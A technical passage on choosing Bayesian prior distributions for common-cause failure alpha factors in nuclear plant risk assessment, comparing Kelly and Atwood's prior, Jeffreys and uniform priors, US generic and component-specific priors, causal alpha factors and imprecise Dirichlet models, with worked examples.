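The half failure in Atwood's prior comes from a convention. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010) point out in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* that the entropy of a continuous quantity has no single definition. Maximizing entropy on the original scale of p gives a nearly exponential distribution when the mean is small, and that prior counts as one imaginary failure instead of half.

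### Extending the method to several alpha factors

Kelly and Atwood (2011), in *Finding a minimally informative Dirichlet prior distribution using least squares*, write that maximizing the entropy does not appear tractable for more than two categories. They instead look for a Dirichlet distribution in which the marginal distribution of each alpha factor is as close as possible to that factor's own constrained prior.

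An exact match is impossible because a Dirichlet distribution has only one weight. For the system with four redundant components and 36 failure events, the prior means are 0.950, 0.030, 0.015 and 0.005. Atwood's 1994 table gives a different weight for each:

| Alpha factor | Prior mean | Constrained prior for this factor alone | Weight in events |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_1 | 0.950 | Beta(7.9, 0.42) | 8.3 |
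| α_2 | 0.030 | Beta(0.45, 14.7) | 15 |
| α_3 | 0.015 | Beta(0.48, 31.3) | 32 |
| α_4 | 0.005 | Beta(0.49, 98) | 98 |

Kelly and Atwood choose the compromise by least squares. When t_1 is close to 1, Troffaes and colleagues report, the solution keeps the specified means and has a weight of approximately

s = 1 / [2(1 − t_1)].

Since s(1 − t_1) is then one half, all joint failures together receive half an imaginary event. In the example, s is 10, divided into 9.5 single failures, 0.3 double, 0.15 triple and 0.05 quadruple. The real record has 35 single failures and one double failure, so the posterior means are

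- α_1 = (35 + 9.5)/46 = 0.967
- α_2 = (1 + 0.3)/46 = 0.028
- α_3 = (0 + 0.15)/46 = 0.0033
- α_4 = (0 + 0.05)/46 = 0.0011

Other priors give very different results for α_4. For several categories, Jeffreys' prior is identical to the simple repair of adding half an event to every count. A uniform prior, under which all possible sets of alpha factors are equally likely, adds one event to every count. The last column uses the four pumps from the earlier examples, with Q_t = 0.001.

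| Method | Weight s | Prior mean of α_4 | Estimate of α_4 | Probability that all four pumps fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | none | 0 | 1 in 930 million |
| Kelly and Atwood's prior | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0011 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 2 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Uniform prior | 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1 in 12,000 |

Troffaes and colleagues print 0.0125 for Jeffreys' prior because they give it a weight of 4. The correct figure is 0.5/38, or 0.0132. The three priors produce estimates of α_4 that differ by a factor of 23, which Troffaes and colleagues call "somewhat alarming".

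### How a low weight can hide a strong assumption

Kelly and Atwood's prior has a low weight so that sparse data can change the estimates. The estimate of α_4 changes too much, falling from 0.005 to 0.0011 after 36 events with no quadruple failure. Such a result is only slightly more likely under the lower value, with a probability of 96 percent if α_4 is 0.0011 and 83 percent if it is 0.005.

The shape of the prior explains this. The marginal prior for α_4 is Beta(0.05, 9.95). Its mean is 1 in 200, but its median is about 1 in 17 million, and there is a 58 percent probability that α_4 is below one in a million. The mean comes almost entirely from a small probability of much larger values, including a 9 percent chance that α_4 exceeds 0.01. A few dozen events without a quadruple failure make the largest values unlikely, which lowers the mean.

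*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* describes the general problem that, when the mean of a proportion is close to zero, lowering the weight does little to spread out its distribution and mostly moves probability even closer to zero. A low weight on the alpha factors can therefore express near certainty that complete failures almost never happen, which is the opposite of what an analyst with little information would want.

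The constrained prior for α_4 alone avoids this. Beta(0.49, 98) puts only about 1 percent probability on values below one in a million, and 36 events without a quadruple failure lower its mean from 0.005 to 0.0037. This estimate is more than three times the one from Kelly and Atwood's prior, although the prior mean and the data are the same. The estimates differ because Kelly and Atwood's weight of 10 represents uncertainty about the total share of joint failures, while the weight of 98 represents uncertainty about complete failures.

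An analyst could use a separate constrained prior for each alpha factor. The estimates would no longer have to add up to 1, but in this example they add up to 1.007, a small inconsistency. For a system that fails only when all four components do, the separate prior for α_4 seems better.

Idaho National Laboratory builds the US industry prior from pooled records. For groups of three or more, this prior has much more weight than Kelly and Atwood's formula would give it. In Ma and colleagues' 2021 version, the weight is 59 events for groups of three and 93 for groups of four, while the formula would give about 26 and 24. For groups of two, the weight is 22.9, slightly below the formula's 24. Applied to the 36 events, the industry prior gives an α_4 of 0.0018, compared with 0.0010 for the same prior means and a weight of 24. Because the record contains no quadruple failures, the heavier prior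 produces the more cautious estimate.

Troffaes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They try a weight of s = 2 with the original prior means, which gives an α_4 of about 0.0003, and reject that value as far too close to zero. They use an interval for s instead.

### Whether the uniform prior is a fair competitor

In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) sees no need to depart from the uniform prior and argues that another "objective" prior proposed for multinomial data is inadequate when some counts are zero. Common-cause failure data usually contain zero counts, and the uniform prior keeps the estimates from falling almost to zero by adding a full imaginary event to each category.

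For redundant safety equipment, however, the uniform prior contains a lot of information, and most of it is wrong. In a group of four, it gives α_1 a mean of 0.25, so an analyst would expect three quarters of all failure events to disable more than one component. Single failures make up about 98 percent of events in the pooled US records, but the prior gives a probability of only 0.1 cubed, or 1 in 1,000, that their share exceeds 90 percent.

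The 36 events are evidence against the uniform prior. Under that prior, all 9,139 ways of dividing 36 events among four multiplicities are equally likely, so the probability of the observed 35 single failures and one double failure is 1 in 9,139. Under Kelly and Atwood's prior, it is about 1 in 9, which is about 1,000 times higher.

The uniform prior also makes the estimated share of joint failures depend on how finely the analyst divides them. With four categories, the estimate for all joint failures together is 4/40, or 10 percent. With only two categories, "single" and "joint", the estimate from the same record is 2/38, or 5.3 percent.

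None of this settles the value of α_4. The uniform prior does badly mainly because it puts too little probability on single failures, and the 36 events contain almost no information about how joint failures divide into double, triple and quadruple ones. A fairer alternative would represent someone who knows that joint failures are rare but has no idea how many components they usually disable. It would keep the realistic mean of 0.950 for α_1 and split the other 0.050 equally among the three joint multiplicities. With a weight of 10, this prior gives an α_4 of 0.0036, which is about three times Kelly and Atwood's estimate, whereas the uniform prior gives 23 times their estimate.

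Kass and Wasserman, who reviewed many formal rules for choosing priors, warn that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. The example with 36 events has three free parameters, but only one event bears on how joint failures divide. Kelly and Atwood's method also uses a default for the prior's weight. Its advantage is that the analyst has to state the prior means openly, so others can check them against pooled records.

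### When the data contradict the prior

A group may also have far more failures than expected under the prior. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros test this with a motor-driven pump whose failure probability has a prior mean of 0.001. The constrained prior is approximately Beta(0.498, 498). If the pump fails on 25 of 50 demands, the posterior mean is only about 0.05, which is a tenth of what Jeffreys' prior gives and implausibly low for a pump with this record.

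The prior resists the data because it has a light tail, meaning that it gives almost no probability to large values. Its 99.9th percentile is about 0.01, so a failure probability near 0.5 is practically excluded from the start. Kelly and colleagues compare it with three alternatives:

- A mixture of two beta distributions, one for a pump in normal condition and one for a degraded pump. They give the degraded state a prior probability of 1 percent and a mean failure probability of 0.01. With ten failures in 50 demands, the estimate is 0.058, compared with 0.019 from the constrained prior.
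- A normal distribution for ln(p/(1 − p)), which has a heavier tail. With more than three failures, the data largely determine the estimate.
- A Cauchy distribution for the same quantity, with a tail so heavy that it has no mean on that scale. It moderates the estimate after zero or one failure, but from two failures onward the estimate follows the data almost as closely as with Jeffreys' prior.

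The mixture requires five parameters, and the other two require numerical integration, which Kelly and colleagues no longer consider an obstacle.

The Dirichlet prior has the same weakness, because its weight is fixed however badly the data fit. The industry prior for groups of two has a mean α_2 of about 0.02. If five of a plant's ten failure events disabled both pumps, the estimate would rise only to 0.17. An analyst should investigate such a plant rather than rely on the updated average. The light tail matters much less for groups without joint failures, because their records are consistent with a prior that makes joint failures rare.

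### Turbine-driven pumps in the 2020 US update

A correction to the 2020 US update shows how much an estimate can change when no joint failure has occurred. Ma and Kvarfordt originally estimated α_2 for turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps from a list of plants that included many with only one such pump. The record contained about 60 single failures to start and no joint failures.

Ma and Kvarfordt then restricted the list to the five reactors with at least two of these pumps: Calvert Cliffs 1 and 2, Davis-Besse, and Turkey Point 3 and 4. None of the 60 failures had occurred at these reactors. The count of joint failures remained zero, but the estimate of α_2 rose from 0.0057 to 0.0205, an increase of 263 percent.

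The industry prior for groups of two, Beta(0.469, 22.4), reproduces both numbers. It is worth 0.469 imaginary joint failures and 22.4 imaginary single failures, or 22.87 events in total. The original estimate was

0.469 / (22.87 + 60.1) = 0.0057.

With no events left, the corrected estimate is simply the prior mean:

0.469 / 22.87 = 0.0205.

The same calculation reproduces the estimates for the other types of failure:

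| Type of failure | Single failures, original list | α_2 | Single failures, corrected list | α_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 60.1 | 0.0057 | 0 | 0.0205 |
| Fails in the first hour of running | 22.5 | 0.0103 | 0 | 0.0205 |
| Fails after the first hour | 10.8 | 0.0139 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Fails while running, at any time | 33.3 | 0.0083 | 1 | 0.0196 |

This formula counts each single failure as evidence against joint failures. That is correct when a second pump is present, because the second pump could have failed too but did not. About 23 such failures halve the estimate. A single failure at a plant with only one pump contains no information about α_2, because a joint failure is impossible there. The original analysis included 60 of these failures and wrongly counted them as evidence that joint failures are unlikely.

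The 60 failures are still useful for estimating Q_t, the probability that one pump fails to start, because a plant's only pump can fail like any other. An analyst therefore has to select the plants for the component failure data separately from the plants for the alpha factors.

The corrected estimate is also much too uncertain to justify three digits. The 90 percent interval of Beta(0.469, 22.4) runs from about 0.00006 to 0.08. When the 60 single failures were mistakenly included, the upper end was about 0.022, so α_2 appeared smaller and more certain than it was.

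Ma and Kvarfordt suggest, among other substitutes, the turbine-driven pumps for high-pressure injection and core cooling at boiling-water reactors. Those pumps had 64 single failures to start and no joint failures, which gives an α_2 of 0.0054. This substitution gives about a quarter of the corrected estimate, close to the original mistaken one. The 64 single failures come from plants that have both kinds of pump, so they are legitimate evidence about those pairs. Whether they are also evidence about auxiliary feedwater pumps is an engineering question, which an analyst cannot settle with the formula.

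Differences between published estimates can also come entirely from single failures. Turbine-driven main feedwater pumps have an α_2 of 0.0168 for failures to start, almost four times the 0.0044 for motor-driven pumps in normally running systems. Neither category had a joint failure, so the data behind these estimates are five single failures for the turbine-driven pumps and 84 for the motor-driven pumps. The rest of each estimate comes from the prior.

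The figure for the motor-driven pumps is the result of a correction that shows how strongly single failures can influence estimates for larger groups. When Ma and Kvarfordt removed the standby system that they had included by mistake, the category lost its two joint failures and 107 single failures. The estimate of α_2 for groups of two fell by 32 percent, but the estimate of α_4 for groups of four rose by 26 percent. This happened because the two joint failures had added little to the mapped count of quadruple failures, while the 107 single failures had lowered the estimate.

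## Choosing which records form the prior

When a group has had no joint failures, its estimate depends mainly on the prior, and so on which records are used to form it. Records from similar equipment are more relevant but may include almost no joint failures, and widening the pool to get more means mixing in unlike equipment. In *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Zhang, Ma and Hunter (2022) count 269 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2015, only 15 of which involved emergency generators.

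For groups of two generators, the narrow pool gives an average α_2 of 0.0079 and the wide pool gives 0.0205, which is 2.6 times as high. A count of 15 has a relative standard error of roughly 26 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Here, mixing unlike equipment probably causes a larger error than the shortage of events does. For larger groups, the shortage can cause the larger error, because the whole country had only 22 complete failures in groups of three or more.

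### Building the US generic prior

NRC has used industry-wide priors since 1998, but for two decades it published no detailed account of how to build them. In 2018 Ma and colleagues described the procedure, relying on NRC's 2010 white paper. It has seven steps, shown here with the 1997–2015 figures for groups of four:

1. Analysts count the common-cause events in groups of each size and set the complete failures aside.
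2. They map the partial events to every group size from 2 to 16. For groups of four, this gives 96.5 single, 80.9 double, 25.9 triple and 4.0 quadruple failures.
3. They fit the regression curve for complete failures.
4. They add the number of complete failures that the curve predicts, here 10.8.
5. They add 5,729 independent failures and divide each count by the total of 5,947. The results are the prior means, including 0.0025 for α_4.
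6. A program called CalcPrior finds a constrained noninformative prior for each mean and combines these into one Dirichlet distribution.
7. As a check, the analysts compare the means of that distribution with those from step 5.

Step 6 reduces 5,947 events to a prior equivalent to only 93. Some reduction is sensible, because thousands of failures of mixed equipment are weaker evidence about one kind of pump than the same number of failures of that pump would be. But the program's constrained priors depend only on the means, so they don't reflect how many events the pool contains or how much its equipment varies.

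A prior with a smaller mean carries more weight. From the same 268 events, Ma and colleagues obtained a prior weight of 23 for groups of two, 396 for groups of eight and 1,652 for groups of 16. Their prior is therefore hardest to change for the largest groups, where the counts depend most on mapping.

The white paper warns that the method needs enough events to give meaningful results. If there are too few, it advises analysts to merge similar categories on engineering grounds.

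### Five versions and a software error

The prior means have changed considerably from one version to the next:

| Version | Data | α_2, groups of two | α_4, groups of four | α_8, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1985–2003 | 0.0309 | 0.0037 | 0.00014 |
| 2005 | 1991–2005 | 0.0406 | 0.0046 | 0.00015 |
| 2007 | 1991–2007 | 0.0257 | 0.0030 | 0.00013 |
| 2010 white paper | 1995–2005 | 0.0175 | 0.0038 | 0.00019 |
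| 2021 | 1997–2015 | 0.0205 | 0.0025 | 0.00024 |

Between the 2005 and 2021 versions, the mean for complete failure roughly halved in groups of two to five but rose by 64 percent in groups of eight. The fitted curve supplies 2.35 of the 2.81 complete failures used to calculate that last mean.

New data cannot account for all the changes. The 2007 version added only two years of data to the 15 used in the 2005 version, yet its α_2 is 37 percent lower. Even if those two years had no joint failures and the usual number of single ones, α_2 would have fallen by only about 12 percent. Either the analysts also changed the selection of events or the method, or the two added years were very unusual. The halving since 2005 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much US plants have improved.

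The updates for 2007, 2009, 2010, 2012 and 2015 all printed the 2007 prior, but the software calculated their estimates from the 2005 prior, whose α_2 is 58 percent higher. The software stores the priors in a fixed table, and Ma and colleagues found that this table still held the 2005 version. The error affected estimates most in categories with few failures of their own.

### Using the same years twice

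A prior should describe what analysts know apart from the data they are about to add. The 2020 update by Ma and Kvarfordt adds failures from 2006–2020 to a prior built from 1997–2015 data, so failures from 2006–2015 are counted twice. In the 2003 and 2005 updates, the prior and the data covered the same years.

Idaho National Laboratory itself objected to this kind of reuse when it reviewed "weakly informed" priors for the NRC. These priors borrowed information from installed components. The developers had used the posterior to modify the prior, so the prior and the data were no longer independent. For this and other reasons, the reviewers considered the distributions deficient for use in risk assessments.

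The generic prior causes a small amount of double counting. Each event in the pool adds 93/5,947 of an event, or about 1/64, to the prior for groups of four, so a failure from 2010 counts as 1.02 events in the final estimate instead of 1.

In a narrow pool, the overlap between the prior and the data causes a different problem. A prior can correct a chance excess of joint failures in one category only if most of its evidence comes from outside that category. The US estimates for emergency diesel generators use six common-cause events from 2006–2020, and some of these are probably also among the 15 events behind the generator prior. The prior then pulls the estimate partly towards the same events the estimate already uses.

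Analysts could avoid the overlap by building the prior from 1997–2005 alone, but those years had the most joint failures, so the prior would probably be too high for plants today. They could instead leave each category's own failures out of its prior. This would keep the recent data but take more work, because every category would need a separate prior.

### A prior for each type of component

Zhang and colleagues divided the US pool into five types of component and repeated the procedure for each. Strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, differ most from the rest:

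| Component type | Common-cause events | α_2, groups of two | α_4, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types (generic prior) | 268 | 0.0205 | 0.0025 |
| Pumps | 47 | 0.0112 | 0.0009 |
| Valves | 123 | 0.0354 | 0.0030 |
| Strainers | 51 | 0.0960 | 0.0099 |
| Generators | 15 | 0.0079 | 0.0008 |
| Other components | 33 | 0.0093 | 0.0016 |

Across all the alpha factors that Zhang and colleagues list, the means for pumps and generators are about 40 to 70 percent below the generic means, and those for valves are 20 to 108 percent above. The means for strainers are 251 to 370 percent above, or 3.5 to 4.7 times the generic means, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as only about two to three times higher.

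In the earlier example of four pumps, each with a failure probability of 0.001, the pump prior would lower the estimated probability that all four fail together from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 270,000.

Zhang and colleagues list 47 events for pumps and 123 for valves, but their worked example for pumps has 123 events, and they don't explain the discrepancy. For groups of four, the example and the published pump prior both have 3.4 double failures for every triple failure, while the valve prior has 2.6. Either someone swapped the two totals, or the pump prior came from valve data.

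The record for motor-driven pumps that fail to start makes a low pump prior plausible. Scaled to groups of two, the published estimates imply about 1.3 double failures among 141 events, or 0.9 percent, whereas the valve mean would imply five double failures.

The choice of prior changes the final estimates less than it changes the prior means. Turbine-driven pumps had about 145 single failures to start and no joint failures. For groups of two, the generic prior is equivalent to 0.469 joint failures in 23 events, so adding the pump data gives an α_2 of 0.469/168, or 0.0028. Judging by the estimates, the pump prior is equivalent to 0.484 joint failures in 43 events, which gives 0.484/188, or 0.0026. The pump prior's mean is 45 percent lower than the generic prior's, but the resulting estimate is only 8 percent lower.

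For failures of all four pumps in a group, the estimate fell by 45 percent, from 0.00097 to 0.00054. The estimate for motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps fell by a similar proportion, from 0.0058 to 0.0031, although one of these pumps' few failure events was a joint failure. In larger groups, the split of joint failures by how many components fail together also comes from the prior.

The weights of the new priors also bear little relation to the evidence behind them. The same rule gives the strainer prior for groups of two a weight of less than four events, although it is based on 51 common-cause events. The generator prior is based on only 15 but has a weight of about 60. Each prior adds the equivalent of at most half a joint failure, however many joint failures the pool contained.

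### A prior for each cause

Analysts can also divide the pool by cause. NRC became interested in this because it assesses how much a particular failure or violation at a plant increased risk. The chance that a second pump also fails depends on whether high humidity or a worn bearing disabled the first. Industry representatives objected that the ordinary alpha factors include causes unrelated to the failure being assessed.

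The causal alpha factor model uses a separate alpha factor for each cause i:

α_k,i = n_k,i / n_i,

where n_k,i is the number of events from cause i that involve k components, and n_i is the number of all failure events from that cause. The ordinary alpha factor is the average of these, weighted by each cause's share of all events:

α_k = Σ (n_i/N) α_k,i.

Updating each cause with its own prior breaks this equality, so analysts rescale the results to restore it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, compare the cause-specific prior means with the generic ones:

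| Cause | Prior means compared with the generic prior |
|---|---|
| Faults inside the component | About 50% lower |
| Design, construction or manufacture | About 40–80% higher |
| Environment | About 2–3 times higher |
| Human error | Up to 25% lower |
| Other or unknown | About 80% lower |

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the ordinary α_2 is 0.0107. It is higher for failures caused by design (0.0152), environment (0.0347) and human error (0.0194). The other two causes have lower values and account for enough failures to bring the average down. Across all equipment categories, the environmental α_2 ranges from about 1 to 16 times the ordinary one.

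Dividing the pool by cause makes the problem with the weights much worse. The "other" cause category had only nine common-cause events from 1997 to 2015. For groups of 16 components, its pool contains 3,327 failure events after scaling, but the resulting prior has a weight of about 25,600, nearly eight times as much. If an analyst then added the same failures as data, they would count almost nine times. The prior outweighs its pool for every group size from five upwards. For groups of 16, the prior mean for the failure of all the components rounds to zero in the published table, so dividing the pool has brought back the zero estimate that a prior is supposed to prevent.

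### The 2026 recommendation and the industry review

At a conference in Pittsburgh in July 2026, Ma, Zhang and their co-authors from Idaho National Laboratory, NRC and the University of California recommended replacing the generic priors in NRC's standard plant models with the component-specific priors at the next update. They also prefer the component-specific priors to the causal alpha factors for assessing individual events, because the causal estimates mix different components and types of failure, and because the cause categories in the database often don't match the violation that NRC is assessing. They add that no further research on the causal model is planned, although NRC is still considering whether to use it.

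The analysts planned to do the next update in 2026 with data from 2011–2025, but by early December there was no sign that it had appeared.

*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) presented the industry's view at the same conference. Wishart works for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and the other two work for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. All three accept that credible cause-level figures would be useful but doubt that the database can supply them.

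Their main objection is that the database allows only one cause per event. In an example they take from the NRC manual, a steam leak makes a room humid, and a pump fails because maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly. The failure could be classified as environmental or as human error. Analysts usually record the most immediate cause, because plant reports often do not identify a deeper one.

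Wishart and colleagues also found that the record of a joint failure and the records of its individual failures can list different causes. In one of their five examples, the joint record lists a construction or installation error, while both individual records list an inadequate procedure. In three of the five, the causes belong to different cause groups, so the disagreement would change the causal alpha factors. In the other two, the cause codes differ but belong to the same group.

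Failures with unknown causes introduce a bias. The unknown-cause code covers two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues think analysts may look harder for a cause when several components fail, or may have fuller descriptions to work from. If so, the low alpha factor for unknown causes reflects how analysts coded the failures. Known causes then look more likely to produce joint failures than they are, because some of their independent failures were coded as unknown.

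Wishart and colleagues want a larger change for extreme environmental conditions. They would model the resulting equipment failures as consequences of those conditions, instead of using an alpha factor. Extreme conditions caused 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures from 2006 to 2020, which gives an α_2 of 0.219, about ten times the generic mean. A surge of debris, for example, can clog the water intake and also force the reactor to shut down, so the equipment fails just when the plant needs it. An alpha factor treats this failure as a random event that could follow any initiating event.

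This would represent the risk more accurately, but it would remove 19 percent of the common-cause events in those years, not counting drifted settings. The alpha factors would fall, and the total risk would be too low unless analysts included those events elsewhere in the model. Wishart and colleagues acknowledge that suitable models may need more research.

Wishart and colleagues also propose dropping any estimate with an error factor above 20. The error factor is usually the 95th percentile of a distribution divided by its median. About a quarter of the causal estimates have error factors above 20. These estimates are very uncertain, but the generic prior for α_4 in groups of four has an error factor of about 33, so the limit would also exclude many of the estimates that matter most for highly redundant systems. They would fill such gaps by other means, such as asking experts.

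Their criticism of dividing sparse data also applies to component-specific priors. They would drop separate estimates for individual systems, because the prior dominates where there are few failures. That dominance is less harmful with component-specific priors, since the failures behind the prior come from similar equipment. Dividing the data by both component type and cause would leave an average of 11 common-cause events per combination. Yet Atwood pointed out that an analysis by cause must also separate component types, because they differ in how susceptible they are to each cause. For estimating a plant's overall risk, division by component is better supported, provided the analysts resolve the pump and valve counts and choose weights that reflect the evidence.

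### Estimating how much to pool

Analysts do not have to choose between one pool and several. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each category of equipment j has its own alpha factor, and these alpha factors come from a shared distribution. For groups of two, the model is

n_j ~ Binomial(N_j, α_j)

α_j ~ Beta(st, s(1 − t)),

where n_j is the number of double failures among N_j events. The analyst also gives the shared mean t and weight s a prior and estimates them from all the categories together.

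If the categories differ no more than chance would explain, the estimate of s is large and every α_j moves close to the shared mean. If they differ widely, s is small and each category's estimate stays close to its own record. The data therefore determine the amount of pooling, which the US procedure fixes by convention. The model estimates the shared distribution and the individual alpha factors together, so it counts each failure only once.

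The five component types show roughly how this works. If their α_2 values are treated as exact, they have a mean of 0.032 and a variance of 0.0014. The weight of a beta distribution is

s = t(1 − t)/variance − 1,

which gives about 21 events. This happens to be close to the generic prior's 23.

Without strainers, the mean is 0.016 and the weight is about 91. For a category with 145 single failures and no joint ones, the estimate of α_2 is 0.0040 with strainers and 0.0062 without them. Removing the type with the most joint failures raises the estimate because the remaining types are so similar that their average gets more weight. With only five types, one type can largely determine s. A full analysis would also allow for chance variation in each type's record, and its prior on s would affect the result. Using many categories instead of five would help, but most have no joint failures.

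The NRC's 1998 guidelines list a hierarchical model of the differences between plants as one way to obtain a prior. According to Ma and colleagues, the constrained noninformative prior is usually broader than the prior from such a model. It therefore describes uncertainty more cautiously but uses less of the information in the data about real differences between plants.

Zheng, Yamaguchi and Takata (2013), in *α-Decomposition for estimating parameters in common cause failure modeling*, apply hierarchical inference to causes. They use a regression to express the overall alpha factors in terms of how often each cause occurs and how readily it produces joint failures. An analyst could then adjust the alpha factors for a plant where, for example, environmental causes are unusually common. This requires records of how often each cause occurs in the system, and Zheng and colleagues recommend building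 databases of them. The adjustment would also need reliable cause coding, which Wishart and colleagues found lacking in the US data.

### Equipment with almost no record

For equipment with no suitable pool, NRC publishes the prior itself as a set of "prior only" alpha factors. These are reasonable if the equipment resembles the average of the US pool, but the calculation does not show whether it does.

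Even familiar equipment can lack a relevant record if it is grouped in an unusual way. For example, some risk models include joint failures of diesel generators that belong to different reactors on the same site, but the US database collects events reactor by reactor. The links between reactors are probably weaker than those within a reactor in most cases, so the published alpha factors may be too high for these groups. Idaho National Laboratory plans to search for joint failures across whole sites, starting with generators, service water pumps, strainers and screens.

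Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have a more general shortage of data, because there are few of them and they contain many components that no water-cooled reactor has. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) describes a study for EDF Energy, which operates the reactors. In preliminary results for several components, the British data alone gave zero for α_3 and all higher alpha factors.

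For components that also exist in water-cooled reactors, the study could take alpha factors from the US database or calculate them from events in the international exchange. For the rest, it was considering NRC's prior-only values, with or without an update from British experience. Combining these records requires care because the rules for counting events differ. The proposed British rules give full weight to standby failures up to one test interval apart, half weight up to two intervals and one-tenth weight up to three. NRC instead considers how many times the second component worked between the two failures.

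Rowlands and El-Shanawany illustrate the update with a hypothetical group of four that has had 11 single failures, two double failures, one triple failure and no quadruple failures. With a uniform Dirichlet prior, α_4 is 1/18, or 0.056. They also try a separate uniform beta prior for each alpha factor, which ordinary software can handle. The four estimates add up to 1.12, which they find surprisingly high. This happens because each separate prior adds one event to the multiplicity in question and one to all the others combined, so every denominator is 16, while the numerators add up to 18.

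Borrowing the US generic prior would change the result far more than choosing between these two methods. It gives an α_4 of 0.0022, about 1/25 of the value obtained with the uniform Dirichlet prior. But it also gives an estimated share of joint failures of 4.6 percent, compared with the 21 percent observed. If the true share were the US average of 2 percent, only about one record in 380 would have at least three joint failures in 14 events. An analyst with such a record should suspect that the foreign prior does not fit the equipment, or at least weight it as far fewer than 93 events.

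British analysts have traditionally managed without joint failure data by using a scored checklist called the Unified Partial Method. The analyst scores a system in eight categories: redundancy and diversity, separation, environmental testing, analysis, understanding, safety culture, operator interaction and environmental control. The scores determine a beta factor. The analyst has to understand the system but need not be an expert on it. The beta factor can reflect plant features that a pooled average hides, such as whether the pumps are in separate rooms.

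The checklist is weak because the weights that turn its scores into a beta factor came originally from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, with little input from operating experience. The method also ignores changes over time and differences between running and standby equipment. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite one comparison in which the method gave significantly higher joint failure probabilities than plant data did, and another study that recommended adjusting three of the weights.

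Alpha factors also require judgement. Rowlands and El-Shanawany point out that the analyst judges what past events mean instead of how well a system is protected. They suggest using the checklist categories to adjust alpha factors from pooled data. A plant with better separation than average would then get a lower α_4 than the pool. The analyst would still need a basis for the size of the adjustment, and testing it would require joint failure records from plants with different levels of protection.

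## Using a set of priors instead of one

Reasonable analysts with the same records can choose different priors. For the system with four components and 36 failure events, the priors compared earlier gave estimates of α_4 from 0.0011 to 0.025. Troffaes and colleagues propose using a set of priors. The analyst updates each one with the same data and reports the lowest and highest posterior means. The choice among the priors in the set hardly matters if these means are close together, but if they are far apart, the data are too sparse to make up for the disagreement between the priors.

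### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

The method extends the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley published in 1996. In Walley's example, someone draws a few coloured marbles from a closed bag and wants to know the probability that the next one will be red. With a uniform prior, the answer depends on how many colours the person lists in advance, although nobody knows which colours are in the bag.

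Walley fixes the weight s and uses every Dirichlet prior with that weight, whatever its means t_k. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, derives the resulting bounds on the posterior mean:

n_k/(N + s) and (n_k + s)/(N + s).

The lower bound comes from assuming that none of the s imaginary events have multiplicity k, and the upper bound from assuming that all of them do. Before any data, the bounds are 0 and 1. After N real events, the distance between them is s/(N + s), so it falls to one half when N reaches s.

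Bernard suggests an s of 1 or 2. A much larger value would make the bounds too wide to be useful, and a much smaller one would exclude the results of standard default priors and classical tests. With s = 2, the 36 events give these bounds:

- α_1: 0.921 to 0.974
- α_2: 0.026 to 0.079
- α_3 and α_4: 0 to 0.053

The share of all joint failures together lies between 1/38 and 3/38, however finely the analyst divides them.

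But an upper bound of 0.053 on α_4 is 21 times the pooled US value. The set includes priors under which nearly every failure event disables all four components, which engineers know is wrong.

### Limiting the prior means

Troffaes and colleagues therefore let each prior mean t_k range only from L_k to U_k, and let s range from s_min to s_max. The posterior mean rises with t_k, and a larger s moves it closer to t_k. The extremes therefore occur at the ends of the ranges:

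- The lower bound is the smaller of (n_k + s_min L_k)/(N + s_min) and (n_k + s_max L_k)/(N + s_max).
- The upper bound is the larger of (n_k + s_min U_k)/(N + s_min) and (n_k + s_max U_k)/(N + s_max).

The table shows the results for the 36 events. In the last column, the prior mean of α_1 can range from 0.950 to 1, and the other prior means can range from zero to the value in the second column.

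| Alpha factor | Prior mean | s = 2 | s from 1 to 10 | s from 1 to 10, range of prior means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α_1 | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.967–0.972 | 0.967–0.978 |
| α_2 | 0.030 | 0.0279 | 0.0278–0.0283 | 0.0217–0.0283 |
| α_3 | 0.015 | 0.0008 | 0.0004–0.0033 | 0–0.0033 |
| α_4 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.00014–0.00109 | 0–0.00109 |

Troffaes and colleagues list 0.0270 as the lowest α_2 in the last column, but that is the value for s = 1. Their formula gives a lower value, 0.0217, for s = 10.

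With s fixed at 2, the usual choice, the estimate of α_4 is 0.0003, the value Troffaes and colleagues rejected. Allowing lower prior means as well does not help, because the upper bound stays at 0.0003. Troffaes and Kelly (2011), in *Modelling Common-Cause Failures Under Severe Prior Uncertainty*, call s = 2 "usually a horrible choice" because it gives zero counts too much influence on the estimates.

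Walley's original model needs only the largest value of s, because its bounds for a larger s always contain those for a smaller one. This is no longer true when the analyst limits the prior means. For example, with a prior mean of exactly 0.005, s = 1 gives 0.00014 and s = 10 gives 0.00109, so neither result contains the other. In *Common-Cause Failure in Wind Turbines*, an early outline of the method, Troffaes and Kelly (2011) considered a range for s mandatory in such cases.

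### Choosing the range for s

Few engineers could say directly how many imaginary events their knowledge is worth. Troffaes and colleagues instead ask them how they would react to hypothetical data. There are two questions:

- How many single failures in a row would it take to halve your upper probability of a joint failure? The answer is s_max.
- How many joint failures in a row would it take to halve your lower probability of a single failure? The answer is s_min.

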